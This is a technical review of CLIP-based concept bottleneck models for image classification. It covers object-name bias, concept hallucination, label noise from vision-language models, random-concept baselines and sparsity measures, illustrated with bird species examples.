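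Such prompts make it unlikely that a list will omit the legs entirely, the way LM4CV's 32 concepts for the birds omitted leg colour. But the language model can still leave out the feature of a part that distinguishes two species, and the ranking can drop it later. Organising the descriptions by part lets the builder check for this. If two species fall into the same group for every part, the list cannot separate them, and the builder can ask how they differ.

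### Learning vectors and replacing them with words

Shang and colleagues look for gaps in the training images. Their Incremental Residual CBM starts with a base list of common concepts and concepts related to the classes, the latter taken from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between words. It also uses a larger bank of candidates, consisting of nouns and adjectives from scene graphs, which are structured descriptions of pictures. The model adds D vectors without names to CLIP's embedding space, and predicts

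ŷ = Ψ_c(W f) + Ψ_r(U f)

where W holds the embeddings of the named concepts, U holds the unnamed vectors, and Ψ_c and Ψ_r are linear classifiers. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each batch of images, train Ψ_c with the named concepts alone.
2. On the same batch, hold Ψ_c fixed and train U and Ψ_r to improve the combined prediction.
3. After this training, remove one unnamed vector. Add a new vector v to the named side, starting near the average embedding of the base concepts.
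4. Train v to improve classification while keeping it close to words in the candidate bank.
5. Repeat the replacement until no unnamed vectors remain.

Holding Ψ_c fixed in the second step matters because it leaves the unnamed vectors to supply what the named concepts lack. The added loss in the fourth step is

L_sim = 1 − (average cosine similarity between v and its M closest candidates)

Shang and colleagues chose M = 5 and gave this loss a weight of 0.1. A larger weight constrained v too much for it to represent a useful concept, and a very small weight left v far from every word.

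They also added unnamed vectors to the Label-free CBM list for CIFAR-10, and accuracy stopped rising after about 15 vectors. A builder can test other concept lists the same way. If accuracy keeps rising as vectors are added, this suggests that the list lacks information about the classes, but the test doesn't show which attributes are missing.

The table below shows percent accuracy on five groups of images from LAD, a dataset with attribute labels, and on the birds. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image features without concepts.

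| Images | Base list | After adding concepts | Human attribute labels | Image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 | 94.3 |
| Electronics | 77.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 86.6 |
| Fruit | 43.6 | 66.2 | 55.4 | 73.9 |
| Hairstyles | 14.3 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 49.2 |
| Vehicles | 75.5 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 86.7 |
| Birds | 59.9 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 72.1 |

The method closes about three quarters of the gap to the image features for fruit, but only a fifth for the birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that common concepts cannot capture the subtle differences between species, and recommend a specialised candidate bank. The current bank's single words may add to the problem, because a weighted sum of the scores for "yellow" and "leg" doesn't record whether the legs are yellow.

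The words it finds also vary in quality. After adding "rough", the model could separate hawthorns from peaches, and a person can check for roughness in a photograph. To separate honeybees from dragonflies, it added "nectar". Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers, but a photograph would rarely show the nectar itself. The word helps the classifier, but its score probably reflects a flower near the insect rather than a visible attribute of the bee.

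### Learning vectors and translating them

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu object that Shang and colleagues' method can find only concepts already in its candidate bank. Their own model, Hybrid CBM, combines fixed phrases from GPT-3.5 with an equal number of learned vectors, which are assigned to classes. After training, a version of GPT-2 translates each vector into a phrase. Liu and colleagues trained this translator to reverse CLIP's text encoder, using about 1.7 million concepts and 570,000 image-concept pairs.

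The training loss is

L = L_cls + λ₁ L_dis + λ₂ L_ort + λ₃ L_align

L_cls is the classification error. L_dis pulls each vector towards images of its class and away from other classes. L_ort reduces overlap between concepts, and L_align keeps the learned vectors distributed like the embeddings of the fixed phrases. Liu and colleagues added these terms one at a time. They judged the names by showing GPT-4o one photograph per bird species and asking whether each of the top five concepts was related to the photograph. All values are percentages, and accuracy is for the whole model, including the fixed phrases.

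| Concepts evaluated | Model accuracy | Names accepted by GPT-4o | Separation between classes | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, L_cls only | 84.60 | 0.05 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Learned, with L_dis | 84.36 | 34.8 | 76.9 | 71.9 |
| Learned, with L_dis and L_ort | 84.29 | 34.1 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Learned, with all losses | 84.54 | 46.2 | 80.0 | 39.8 |
| Selected GPT-3.5 phrases | – | 48.5 | 86.2 | 19.3 |

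The 0.05 percent is probably a misprint. Five concepts for each of 200 photographs make 1,000 judgements, so the smallest possible share above zero is 0.1 percent. Liu and colleagues give a more exact figure of 0.047 elsewhere, which would make sense as a fraction, or 4.7 percent. Either way, almost all the names were wrong and the model was as accurate as before. The same vectors also had perfect separation between classes, which is a form of spread.

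With all the losses, GPT-4o accepted nearly as many names for the learned vectors as for the GPT-3.5 phrases. But GPT-4o was instructed to accept a concept with "any relationship with the image", which is a lenient criterion. In a printed example, it appears to have accepted "most abundant albatross species", a fact that no photograph could show.

The losses can also introduce object-name bias. L_dis includes a penalty on the distance between 0.85 and a vector's similarity to its class name. Liu and colleagues intend this to prevent excessive similarity, but it also pulls vectors with low similarity towards the name. They count similarity to the class name as a merit, although in an explanation it is a warning sign of object-name bias. Even with all the losses, the learned vectors are about twice as similar to the class names as the GPT-3.5 phrases are.

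### Whether a learned vector means what its name says

Liu and colleagues open with the example of a palm warbler, for which the model learned a concept that the translator named "yellowish throat", a plausible visible attribute missing from the fixed phrases. The translator named another learned concept for the same bird "lays 3-5 eggs". The model learned this vector from photographs to help identify the species, so the vector must respond to something in them, but that can hardly be the number of eggs. The translator has to produce a phrase for every vector, even when no phrase matches it well.

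The risk is smaller when a method replaces the vector with the embedding of its new name, because the explanation at least shows the text that CLIP scored. If only the name changes, the score still comes from the original vector, and the name is a guess about what that vector represents. A builder can test the name by encoding it with CLIP, substituting that embedding for the vector and retraining the final classifier. If accuracy falls, the vector carried information that its name does not convey.

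Liu and colleagues ran a related test, replacing the learned vectors with captions generated from sample images. Accuracy fell from 88.0 to 81.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4 to 60.7 percent on CIFAR-100. These captions were not the names of the learned vectors, so the result doesn't show how much those names miss, but it suggests that putting the same kind of visual information into words reduces accuracy.

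Gong and colleagues name a concept from its highest-scoring images, which ties the name to something the vector responds to. But those images may share several properties. If they all show gulls with yellow legs standing on sand, the concept could be named "yellow legs" when the vector responds to the sand. Scoring photographs of the same species on water or grass, with the legs visible, would show which property the vector responds to.

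## Checking whether CLIP detects the concepts it scores

After removing object names, checking the phrases and adding missing attributes, a builder still relies on CLIP to recognise each attribute in a photograph. Testing CLIP separately from the list requires expert-defined attributes and human labels showing which ones each image has.

### Expert attributes and human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues used three datasets that provide both: the 200 bird species, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) and RIVAL, which has a short list of visual attributes. They scored the attributes with CLIP, trained a linear final classifier on the scores, and measured class accuracy and concept accuracy, in percent:

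| Dataset | Concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 312 | 75.8 | 24.4 |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.1 | 49.0 |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.6 | 58.9 |

The classifier does well on all three datasets, although the concept scores it uses often contradict human annotations. Part of the shortfall in concept accuracy on AwA2 comes from attributes that images can't show, such as "smelly". But the gap between class accuracy and concept accuracy is widest on the bird dataset, where nearly all the attributes are visible.

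Selvaraj and colleagues compare CLIP's scores with the human labels but give no formula for concept accuracy. They cite Koh and colleagues as a precedent, yet the figures are unlikely to be a plain count of correct yes-or-no answers. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, so a model that always answered "no" would score far above 24 percent. A more plausible measure is the overlap between the labels and the highest scores:

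concept accuracy = |T ∩ P| / |P|

Here P is the set of concepts that people marked as present, and T is the set of concepts with the highest CLIP scores, limited to the same size as P. If people marked 30 attributes in a photograph, an accuracy of 24.4 percent would mean that about seven of CLIP's top 30 were right, while a random choice would get about three right. On this reading, CLIP detects something, but most of the concepts it ranks highest are wrong. The figure can't be compared with the error of about 3 percent that Koh and colleagues reported for their bird model. The three percentages also don't show how much harder the birds are than the other datasets, because random choices do better when a larger share of the listed concepts is present.

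Selvaraj and colleagues noticed that CLIP tends to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts. A photograph of a vermilion flycatcher, which they describe by its red body and black wings, could therefore also get a high score for "red wings". The California gull is mostly white and grey, so the bias would favour "white legs" over "yellow legs", which distinguish it from the western gull. CLIP seems to detect a colour and a body part in a picture without reliably linking them. Kang and colleagues described the same difficulty for pictures with several objects.

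A builder can check for this bias with few labels. CLIP scores one photograph against "yellow legs", "pink legs", "white legs" and "black legs", and the builder checks whether the right colour scores highest. Because the prompts differ only in the colour word, anything besides colour that raises the score for legs affects them all about equally.

### The same class with and without the attribute

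Concept accuracy shows how often CLIP's scores differ from people's judgments, but not what CLIP responds to instead. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image's class raises a concept's score even when the concept is not visible, an effect they call concept hallucination.

Kazmierczak and colleagues' test compares three groups of images for each concept. For the concept "tail", these could be foxes whose tails are visible, foxes whose tails are not, and animals of a class without tails. For each combination of classes and concept, they drew random images ten times and averaged CLIP's score for the concept within each group. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept had the higher average.

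The concepts were parts of everyday objects for ImageNet, body parts for the birds, and elements such as arches and domes for MonumAI, a collection of monuments in different architectural styles. The scores below appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Class with the concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
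| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, the score falls by 4.53 from images where the part is visible to images of the other class. Hiding the part accounts for only 0.17 of that drop, and the change of class accounts for the rest. On the bird images, hiding the part makes no difference. So a high score for "tail" mostly means that the image shows a kind of animal that has a tail. A search for class names cannot find this form of object-name bias, because "tail" is not a class name.

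The failure rate compares averages over groups of images, so a rate of 40 percent does not mean that CLIP misjudges 40 percent of single images. If the visible part had no effect on the score, the rate would be about 50 percent, as it is for the birds. Averaging removes much of the variation between images, so even a small consistent effect should have produced a much lower rate.

In this test, a missing tail or beak is usually due to the bird's pose or the photograph's framing, which may also change the score. The test also covers only whole parts, without colours or shapes. CLIP could respond more strongly to visible yellow legs than to legs in general, although the colour spreading on the birds gives little reason to expect this.

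A builder can easily adapt this design by scoring photographs of California gulls on sand and floating on water for "yellow legs", then counting how often a random gull with visible legs outscores a random gull without. If this happens 50 percent of the time, the score carries no information about the legs once the species is known. Adding photographs of gulls on sand with their legs hidden behind a rock would show whether the sand itself raises the score.

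### When wrong labels cancel out

Many bottlenecks, including Label-free CBM, use CLIP's scores as labels to train a concept layer on a fixed network. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when this layer can average out CLIP's mistakes over thousands of images.

For an image x, let f_j(x) be the j-th feature of the fixed network, c̃(x) the label from CLIP for one concept, c*(x) the true value and ĉ(x) the layer's prediction. The layer is linear, and its loss is a standard one such as squared error or cross-entropy. Training reaches its minimum when the remaining errors against the labels have no relation to any feature:

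E[(ĉ(x) − c̃(x)) · f_j(x)] = 0 for every j

The layer would be optimal for the true concept if the same held with c* in place of c̃. Adding and subtracting c̃ gives

E[(ĉ − c*) · f_j] = E[(ĉ − c̃) · f_j] + E[(c̃ − c*) · f_j]

and the first term on the right is zero after training. What remains is the gradient condition: the layer has learned the true concept only if

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) · f_j(x)] = 0 for every j

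The condition holds if the labels are all correct or if their errors are unrelated to the network's features. It fails if the labels are wrong whenever the image has a particular feature.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. In a small version with made-up numbers, four kinds of picture are equally common, and the network has one feature for water, one for a boat's hull and a constant. The labels are right except that open water always gets the label "boat".

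| Picture | Water | Hull | True value | Label | Error | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Empty sea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average of error times water is 1/4, so the condition fails. With squared error, the layer learns

score = 0.25 + 0.5 · water + 0.5 · hull

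when the correct answer would have been the hull alone. The empty sea and the boat on a trailer now have the same score, and more pictures of the same kinds would not change that. Only one label in four was wrong.

Now suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong again, but at random. The average label is 0.75 for pictures of boats and 0.25 for the others. The layer learns 0.25 + 0.5 · hull, with no weight on water, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates the boats perfectly.

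Random flips don't strictly meet the gradient condition, because they lower the label on average when a hull is present and raise it when one is absent. They pull the scores toward the middle but leave them in the right order, so a builder can tolerate this noise if they need only a ranking or a yes-or-no answer, but not if they want to read the score as a probability.

### A test with a known rule

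To see the effect in a trained model, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn objects such as a red striped square. The shape, colour and texture of every object are known, and so is the rule that uses them to assign the object to one of 36 classes. They trained a bottleneck in the usual way, then replaced its final classifier with this rule, a test that real photographs rarely allow. If the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, the rule should predict the right class.

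They trained the concept layer on true labels with 25 percent random errors, and on labels from three models. CLIP and DINOv3 compare whole images with text. Grounding DINO is the object detector from VLG-CBM. All values are shares of correct answers:

| Source of the labels | Concepts, against the truth | Class, trained classifier | Class, known rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
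| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not have revealed the problem, just as it could not for random projections. The layer trained on noisy labels matched those labels only 75 percent of the time but the true labels 98 percent, so it had recovered the concepts more accurately than the labels it learned from. The layer trained on CLIP's labels matched them slightly more often, at 79 percent, but had learned CLIP's mistakes.

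The detector's row shows the best concept accuracy of the three models but a class accuracy barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing. Concept accuracy here appears to count yes-or-no answers, so a model can score well by marking most concepts absent. If there were three shapes, three colours and four textures, each object would have three of the ten concepts, and a layer that never detected anything would still be right 70 percent of the time. The rule, however, depends on the concepts that are present. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector had trouble recognising these, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

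DINOv3 shows the reverse. A model that gets 58 percent of the concepts right could not get every concept right in 78 percent of the images, so the rule must use more than yes-or-no answers, presumably the relative sizes of the scores. If so, the scores rank the colours or shapes fairly well even where the cut-off between present and absent is wrong. Anyone measuring concept accuracy should therefore report separately how often the model recognises present concepts and how often it rejects absent ones, and should also check the ranking.

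The 0.04 is probably a poor indication of how the detector would do on birds. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the switch to geometric shapes on white backgrounds. It may detect "striped" more easily on a zebra than on a drawn square. The same objection applies to CLIP to some degree, since drawn shapes are not typical of captioned photographs.

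The systematic errors also occur outside drawings. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared labels from all three models with human labels for the first 50 attributes of the bird dataset. Each model's errors correlated significantly with the network's features, while randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels produced no such correlation. The researchers did not apply a known rule to the birds, so it is unclear how much damage the errors do there.

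They propose ranking sources of labels by the average strength of this correlation. On Elements it is 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which would make Grounding DINO, the detector, the best choice. But with the known rule, the detector came last by a wide margin. The average isn't enough on its own for choosing a labelling model, because the differences are small and it doesn't reflect how many errors a source makes or which concepts they affect. Computing it also requires true labels, and anyone who has those can check the concepts directly.

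### Correcting scores with a few human labels

The most direct repair is to show the model what people mean by each concept. Selvaraj and colleagues leave CLIP as it is and add a learned correction to each score:

score of concept i = sim(image, promptᵢ) + g(image) · wᵢ

Here g(image) is the average of CLIP's internal representations of the image patches, normalised, and wᵢ is a vector of 768 weights learned for concept i. The correction doesn't depend on the wording of the phrase. Human labels determine what it measures, but only a few images per class have them, so the training combines three losses:

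L = L_concept + L_contrastive + L_class

L_concept applies only to labelled images and penalises the difference between the scores and the human labels. L_class is the usual classification error. L_contrastive spreads the effect of the labels to other images by pairing images i and j of the same class in each batch:

L_contrastive = average of −log( exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(sim(Cᵢ, C_m)/τ) )

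where C is an image's full list of concept scores and τ is a constant. The loss is low when two images of one class have similar scores and images of other classes have different ones.

Concept accuracy rose from 24.4 to 63.5 percent on the birds, from 49.0 to 81.1 on AwA2 and from 58.9 to 77.5 on RIVAL. Class accuracy also rose, by 2.8 to 5.6 points. On microscope images of white blood cells with 31 expert attributes, attribute accuracy rose from 42.6 to 64.2 percent, compared with 66.1 for a network trained to predict the attributes directly. But that test used half of all the attribute labels, a large share for a method meant to save labelling.

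The correction also helps other networks. Selvaraj and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to copy concept scores for the bird images, and then trained a sparse classifier on top. The network reached a concept accuracy of 16.5 percent when it copied CLIP's own scores and 62.8 percent when it copied the corrected ones. Any bottleneck that learns from CLIP's labels could in principle use corrected labels instead.

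The contrastive loss can make the scores describe the class rather than the photograph. It rewards giving all images of a class the same scores, so a California gull in deep water would tend to get the same high score for "yellow legs" as one on the beach. It also treats images of different classes as having different concepts, although two species of gull share most of theirs. The corrected scores could therefore agree better with the labels and still contain the hallucination that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured. Running their test on the corrected scores would show whether this happens.

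Even after the correction, the model misclassified 27 of 30 test photographs of California gulls, 13 of them as western gulls. Selvaraj and colleagues found that the two species had nearly identical concept scores. The researchers found the same problem with common and Arctic terns, so they added 32 of LaBo's phrases for each of the four species and a small classifier for these species alone. The model then misclassified 14 of the California gull photographs, four of them as western gulls. Accuracy over all 200 species rose from 81.5 to 82.6 percent.

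These gains deserve some caution. Selvaraj and colleagues used the test photographs to find the confused species and then measured the improvement on the same photographs. They also scored the 128 new phrases with plain CLIP, without the learned correction, so the model may now tell the gulls apart using the kind of score that their own test had shown to be unreliable. A builder who follows this procedure should choose the species on separate validation images and collect some labels for the new phrases too.

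The number of labels needed depends on the method and the data. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, generate provisional labels for the unlabelled images and align those images with the concepts during training. With 10 percent of the data labelled, concept accuracy over four datasets averaged 2.44 percent below the best model trained on full labels, and class accuracy averaged 3.93 percent below. For the birds, 10 percent would be about 590 images, or three per species. If each image needs judgements on 312 attributes, people would still have to make some 184,000 judgements, so a shorter list makes this repair much less work.

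The labelled images should come from the task itself. On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained concepts on correctly labelled but very different pictures, such as abstract striped patterns for "striped". The concept layer was 98 percent accurate on pictures like those but only 77 percent accurate on the actual task, and accuracy with the known rule fell to 0.21. Pictures of striped fabrics would be similarly poor training data for the stripes on a bird's head.

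They propose a check for this that requires no concept labels. Train a simple classifier on the network's features to tell the borrowed images from the task's own images, and let ε be its error rate. The estimated distance between the two collections is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy lost in moving from one collection to the other. When the birds were compared with a general collection of labelled concepts, the correlation was above 0.85.

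### Making the score depend on a place in the image

To label a photograph "yellow legs", a detector has to find a region that fits the phrase, whereas CLIP gives only a single score for the whole image. Srivastava and colleagues train VLG-CBM's concept layer to predict the detector's yes-or-no labels, and separately limit how many concepts each decision may use. A person can check the detector's boxes to see whether it marked the legs or the bill as "yellow legs", which is much quicker than labelling from scratch.

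However, searching each training image only for its own class's phrases may introduce systematic errors. If "white belly" is on the California gull's list but not the western gull's, every western gull image gets a 0 for it, even if the bird's belly is white. These errors are determined by the species, so they are likely to violate the gradient condition, and the layer may learn "white belly" partly as a sign of the California gull. Searching every image for every phrase would avoid this but take far longer. A compromise is to also search each image for the phrases of the most similar classes, where shared attributes matter most.

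The labels also record only whether the detector found a concept, not where. A layer trained on them can still learn to predict yellow legs from the rest of the bird if that kind of bird usually has yellow legs. Selvaraj and colleagues cite earlier findings that bottlenecks often predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image, and note that hardly anyone has studied this in CLIP-based models.

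Kazmierczak and colleagues try to correct CLIP's score from the inside instead. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and combines them through many units called attention heads, arranged in layers. The score for a text T is then approximately a sum over patches i, layers l and heads h:

S(image, T) = Σ A_{i,l,h}(T) + ε

where each A is one contribution and ε collects the remaining terms. Adding up the contributions for each patch gives a map of where the score came from. Their method, CHILI, first filters out isolated patches with unusually strong signals, which tend to store information about the whole image. It then separates the contributions into those related to the object itself and those related to its context, and keeps only the object part. For a gull with hidden legs, this should remove whatever the sea and the rest of the bird add to "yellow legs". Kazmierczak and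 colleagues report that bottlenecks built this way lose only a little class accuracy.

A multimodal language model can also supply labels. The builder asks it whether a concept is present in the image and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, as Schmalwasser and colleagues describe. The builder can ask more exact questions than a CLIP prompt allows, such as whether the legs are visible at all, but the model's answer may still come from learned associations with gulls rather than from the image.

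Labels from all of these models match expert labels better on some tasks than on others, and a concept with accurate labels can still do poorly on other measures of quality. The builder therefore needs human labels for a sample of their own images, even when a model labels the rest. The sample should include photographs in which the attribute is hidden or has an unusual colour, because in ordinary photographs a score that tracks the species can't be distinguished from one that tracks the legs.

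## Testing whether predictions depend on what the concepts mean

Even when CLIP scores an attribute correctly, the final classifier may use the score for something else, because training rewards it only for predicting the right class. The basic control is to replace the concept phrases with an equal number of random strings, retrain the model with the same images, network and training procedure, and compare the two accuracies. If they are about the same, the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its predictions depend on what its concepts mean.

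### Classifying images with Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tried this on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Their model resembles Label-free CBM, with linear layers throughout, but it is trained to match scores from SAIL, another vision-language model, instead of CLIP. One concept list contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "yeoxs", and another contained words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". Accuracy was over 85 percent with either list. The linear model with GPT-3's concepts reached 88.0 percent, and a linear classifier applied directly to the image features reached 91.3 percent.

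The control was not quite fair, since there were fewer random strings than the 4,751 concepts in GPT-3's list. But a shorter list should be a handicap, and the random strings did well despite it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues built bottlenecks without text, using random weighted sums of the network's image features as "concepts", and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with concepts from labelled images, ConceptNet or a GPT model did only marginally better than those with the same number of random concepts. The pattern was similar on the birds, CIFAR-10 and the computer-drawn Elements images.

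Yan and colleagues had noticed the effect in 2023, when they used one to five random English words as each concept to classify the birds. With 512 concepts, the random words were as accurate as GPT-3's descriptors. Halving the number of concepts made little difference, but with 64, the random words' accuracy dropped sharply. Each concept consisted only of random words, whereas Roth and colleagues added random words to prompts containing the class name.

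These results do not prove that a model with real concepts ignores their meaning, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Tapli and colleagues reasonably want the comparison to become standard practice, but failing it shows only that the model's accuracy is not evidence that its predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The builder then needs to test how the model uses its concept scores.

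### Why nonsense works

In a linear bottleneck, a matrix W_c turns the image features f into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns those into class scores. The two multiply into one:

class scores = W_f (W_c f) = (W_f W_c) f

A small example shows how the final classifier can undo a meaningless concept layer. Suppose the network has two features, f₁ for how yellow a gull's legs are and f₂ for how dark its back is. To separate California gulls from western gulls, which have pink legs and darker backs, a good rule is

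preference for California gull = 3f₁ − f₂

Two nonsense concepts now mix the features:

"yeoxs" = 2f₁ + f₂

"mdacdbud" = f₁ + f₂

As matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, the concept layer and its inverse are

W_c = [2 1; 1 1]

W_c⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

Multiplying the original weights by the inverse gives the weights that the final classifier needs:

(3, −1) W_c⁻¹ = (4, −5)

For a photograph with f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, the original rule gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The nonsense concepts score 2.5 and 1.5, and 4 × 2.5 − 5 × 1.5 is also 2.5. The result still favors the California gull and depends on the photograph in the same way, but the explanation now lists 10 points for "yeoxs" and −7.5 for "mdacdbud".

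The same thing happens when the nonsense consists of text. Let v be the vision-language model's embedding of the image and T the matrix of phrase embeddings, so that the scores to imitate are T v. A linear layer that imitates them by least squares learns

W_c = T M

where M is the best linear prediction of v from the network's features. New phrases change T but leave M as it was. With enough independent phrases, the final classifier can undo T, by the same algebra that Shang and colleagues used for CLIP's scores, and work with M f.

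Yan and colleagues suspect that random words succeed because their embeddings are nearly at right angles, but the embeddings only need to be linearly independent for the argument to hold. In the gull example, the two nonsense directions are only 18 degrees apart, and the classifier compensates with larger weights. Compensating is harder if training penalises large weights or the scores are noisy.

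Because the two matrices in a linear bottleneck multiply into one, a long concept list places almost no restriction on the classifier, and nothing in the design forces it to use the attributes as named. But the matrices would also multiply into one if every score measured its attribute perfectly, so the classifier could still be using the attributes as named. Tapli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a linear bottleneck ignores its concept layer entirely.

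### Short lists and sparse classifiers

Suppose the list in the example contains only "yeoxs". The California gull scores 2.5. A western gull with pink legs and a very dark back (f₁ = 0, f₂ = 2.5) also scores 2.5, so no weight can separate the two birds. The single concept "yellow legs", which equals f₁, gives the California gull 1 and the western gull 0. Separating classes with nonsense concepts takes several of them, while one good attribute may be enough.

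Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Take any linear classifier with weights w on d image features, and try to reproduce its output from k random concepts. The expected squared error satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d

E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max measures how widely the features vary in their most variable direction. With 512 features, 64 random concepts lower the bound by only an eighth, while 256 halve it. This fits what Yan and colleagues saw with random words, although the bound concerns the error in the class scores and a model can tolerate a good deal of that before its predictions change.

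Even a list of fewer than d random concepts may retain all the information in a network's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that these features probably occupy far fewer than d dimensions. If they lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly.

Because shortening the list also leaves attributes out, Srivastava and colleagues prefer to keep a long list and limit how many concepts each class uses. They measure this by the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

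NEC = (1/C) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, and the bracket equals 1 when the weight between concept i and class j is non-zero. The 25 to 35 weights per class in Label-free CBM correspond to an NEC of about 30. Srivastava and colleagues recommend an NEC of 5, which leaves few enough weights for a person to read through. They start with a strong penalty on the weights, relax it until the NEC is close to 5, and then delete the smallest weights to remove any excess.

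The table compares an untrained, random concept layer with two trained ones. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Random, average over NEC 5 to 30 | Random, NEC 5 | Label-free CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.2 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| Birds | 73.4 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| Places365 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.0 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |

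On four of the datasets, the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intended, and the random layer is much less accurate. On the bird dataset, however, five random concepts per species give 68.9 percent accuracy, only seven points less than VLG-CBM and 15 points more than Label-free CBM.

One reason may be that the network's features group the bird photographs by species before any concepts are applied, so a few random directions could be enough to tell many species apart. Tapli and colleagues describe the ResNet-18 they use for the birds as already fine-tuned on that dataset, and Srivastava and colleagues probably used a similar one. The classifier also picks the five concepts for each species from 512 random ones, and the theorem doesn't cover this selection because it assumes k concepts drawn at random. So an NEC of 5 reduces leakage without ruling it out, and the random baseline has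 to be measured on each dataset.

NEC also heavily penalizes models with dense classifiers. When every class uses every concept, as in LM4CV, an NEC of 5 limits the model to five concepts for the whole dataset. Under this limit, LM4CV reaches only 14.6 percent on CIFAR-100, half the accuracy of the random layer, which can use a different five concepts for each class.

In a related test, Srivastava and colleagues checked whether the few concepts that an explanation displays account for the prediction. They kept only the five largest weights per species in bird models and measured the share of predictions that changed. It was 49 percent for Label-free CBM, 81 percent for LaBo and 98 percent for LM4CV. For VLG-CBM it was 0.12 percent, as expected, because the model was trained with an NEC of 5 and had hardly any other weights to remove. For the other three, a list of the five concepts with the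 largest weights leaves out much of what determines the prediction.

A model can pass these tests even if its concepts don't match their names. Beating random directions shows that the concept layer has learned something useful, but that might be the species rather than the named concepts. A unit named "yellow legs" that actually detects California gulls would improve accuracy, keep the NEC low and survive the pruning.

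### Giving the classifier the true attributes

Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, trained the final classifier on CLIP's scores for the 312 bird attributes, then tested it with the true labels in place of the scores. If the classifier has learned that yellow legs count towards the California gull, correct information about the legs should improve its predictions. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the true labels.

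| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | True labels | 98.0% |
| CLIP scores | CLIP scores | 52.6% |
| CLIP scores | True labels | 8.0% |
| CLIP scores | True labels for the attributes present, CLIP scores for the rest | 32.9% |

The 98.0 percent accuracy shows that the attributes are enough to identify the species. Given the same labels, the classifier trained on CLIP's scores is only 8.0 percent accurate. The labels are majority votes within each species, so the classifier receives the same input and gives the same answer for every photograph of a species. It therefore recognises about 16 of the 200 species from a correct description.

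The failure is less extreme when there are fewer species to choose from. With five randomly chosen species and five training images of each, accuracy fell from 87.3 to 66.0 percent, still well above the 20 percent expected from guessing. The classifier's weights evidently contain some accurate information about the attributes, enough to separate species that look quite different.

The change of scale may explain part of the drop. The true labels are zeros and ones, while CLIP's similarities vary within a narrow range. Replacing each score aᵢ with a label cᵢ changes the score of class j by

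Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

and this sum can favour some classes over others even if the weights are sensible. It may also be why accuracy recovers to 32.9 percent when most of the inputs stay as they were. Yun and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the classifier relies on irrelevant attributes, which is plausible but not the only explanation. A fairer swap would replace each label with CLIP's average score for images that have the attribute, or for images that lack it.

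Their analysis of the weights avoids this problem. For a species with k true attributes, they took the k largest weights and counted how many belonged to those attributes. The share was 96.5 percent for the classifier trained on true labels and 37.6 percent for the one trained on CLIP's scores. If a species has about 28 of the 312 attributes, chance would give 9 percent. So the largest weights in the classifier trained on CLIP's scores belong to true attributes much more often than chance, but most still belong to attributes the species lacks.

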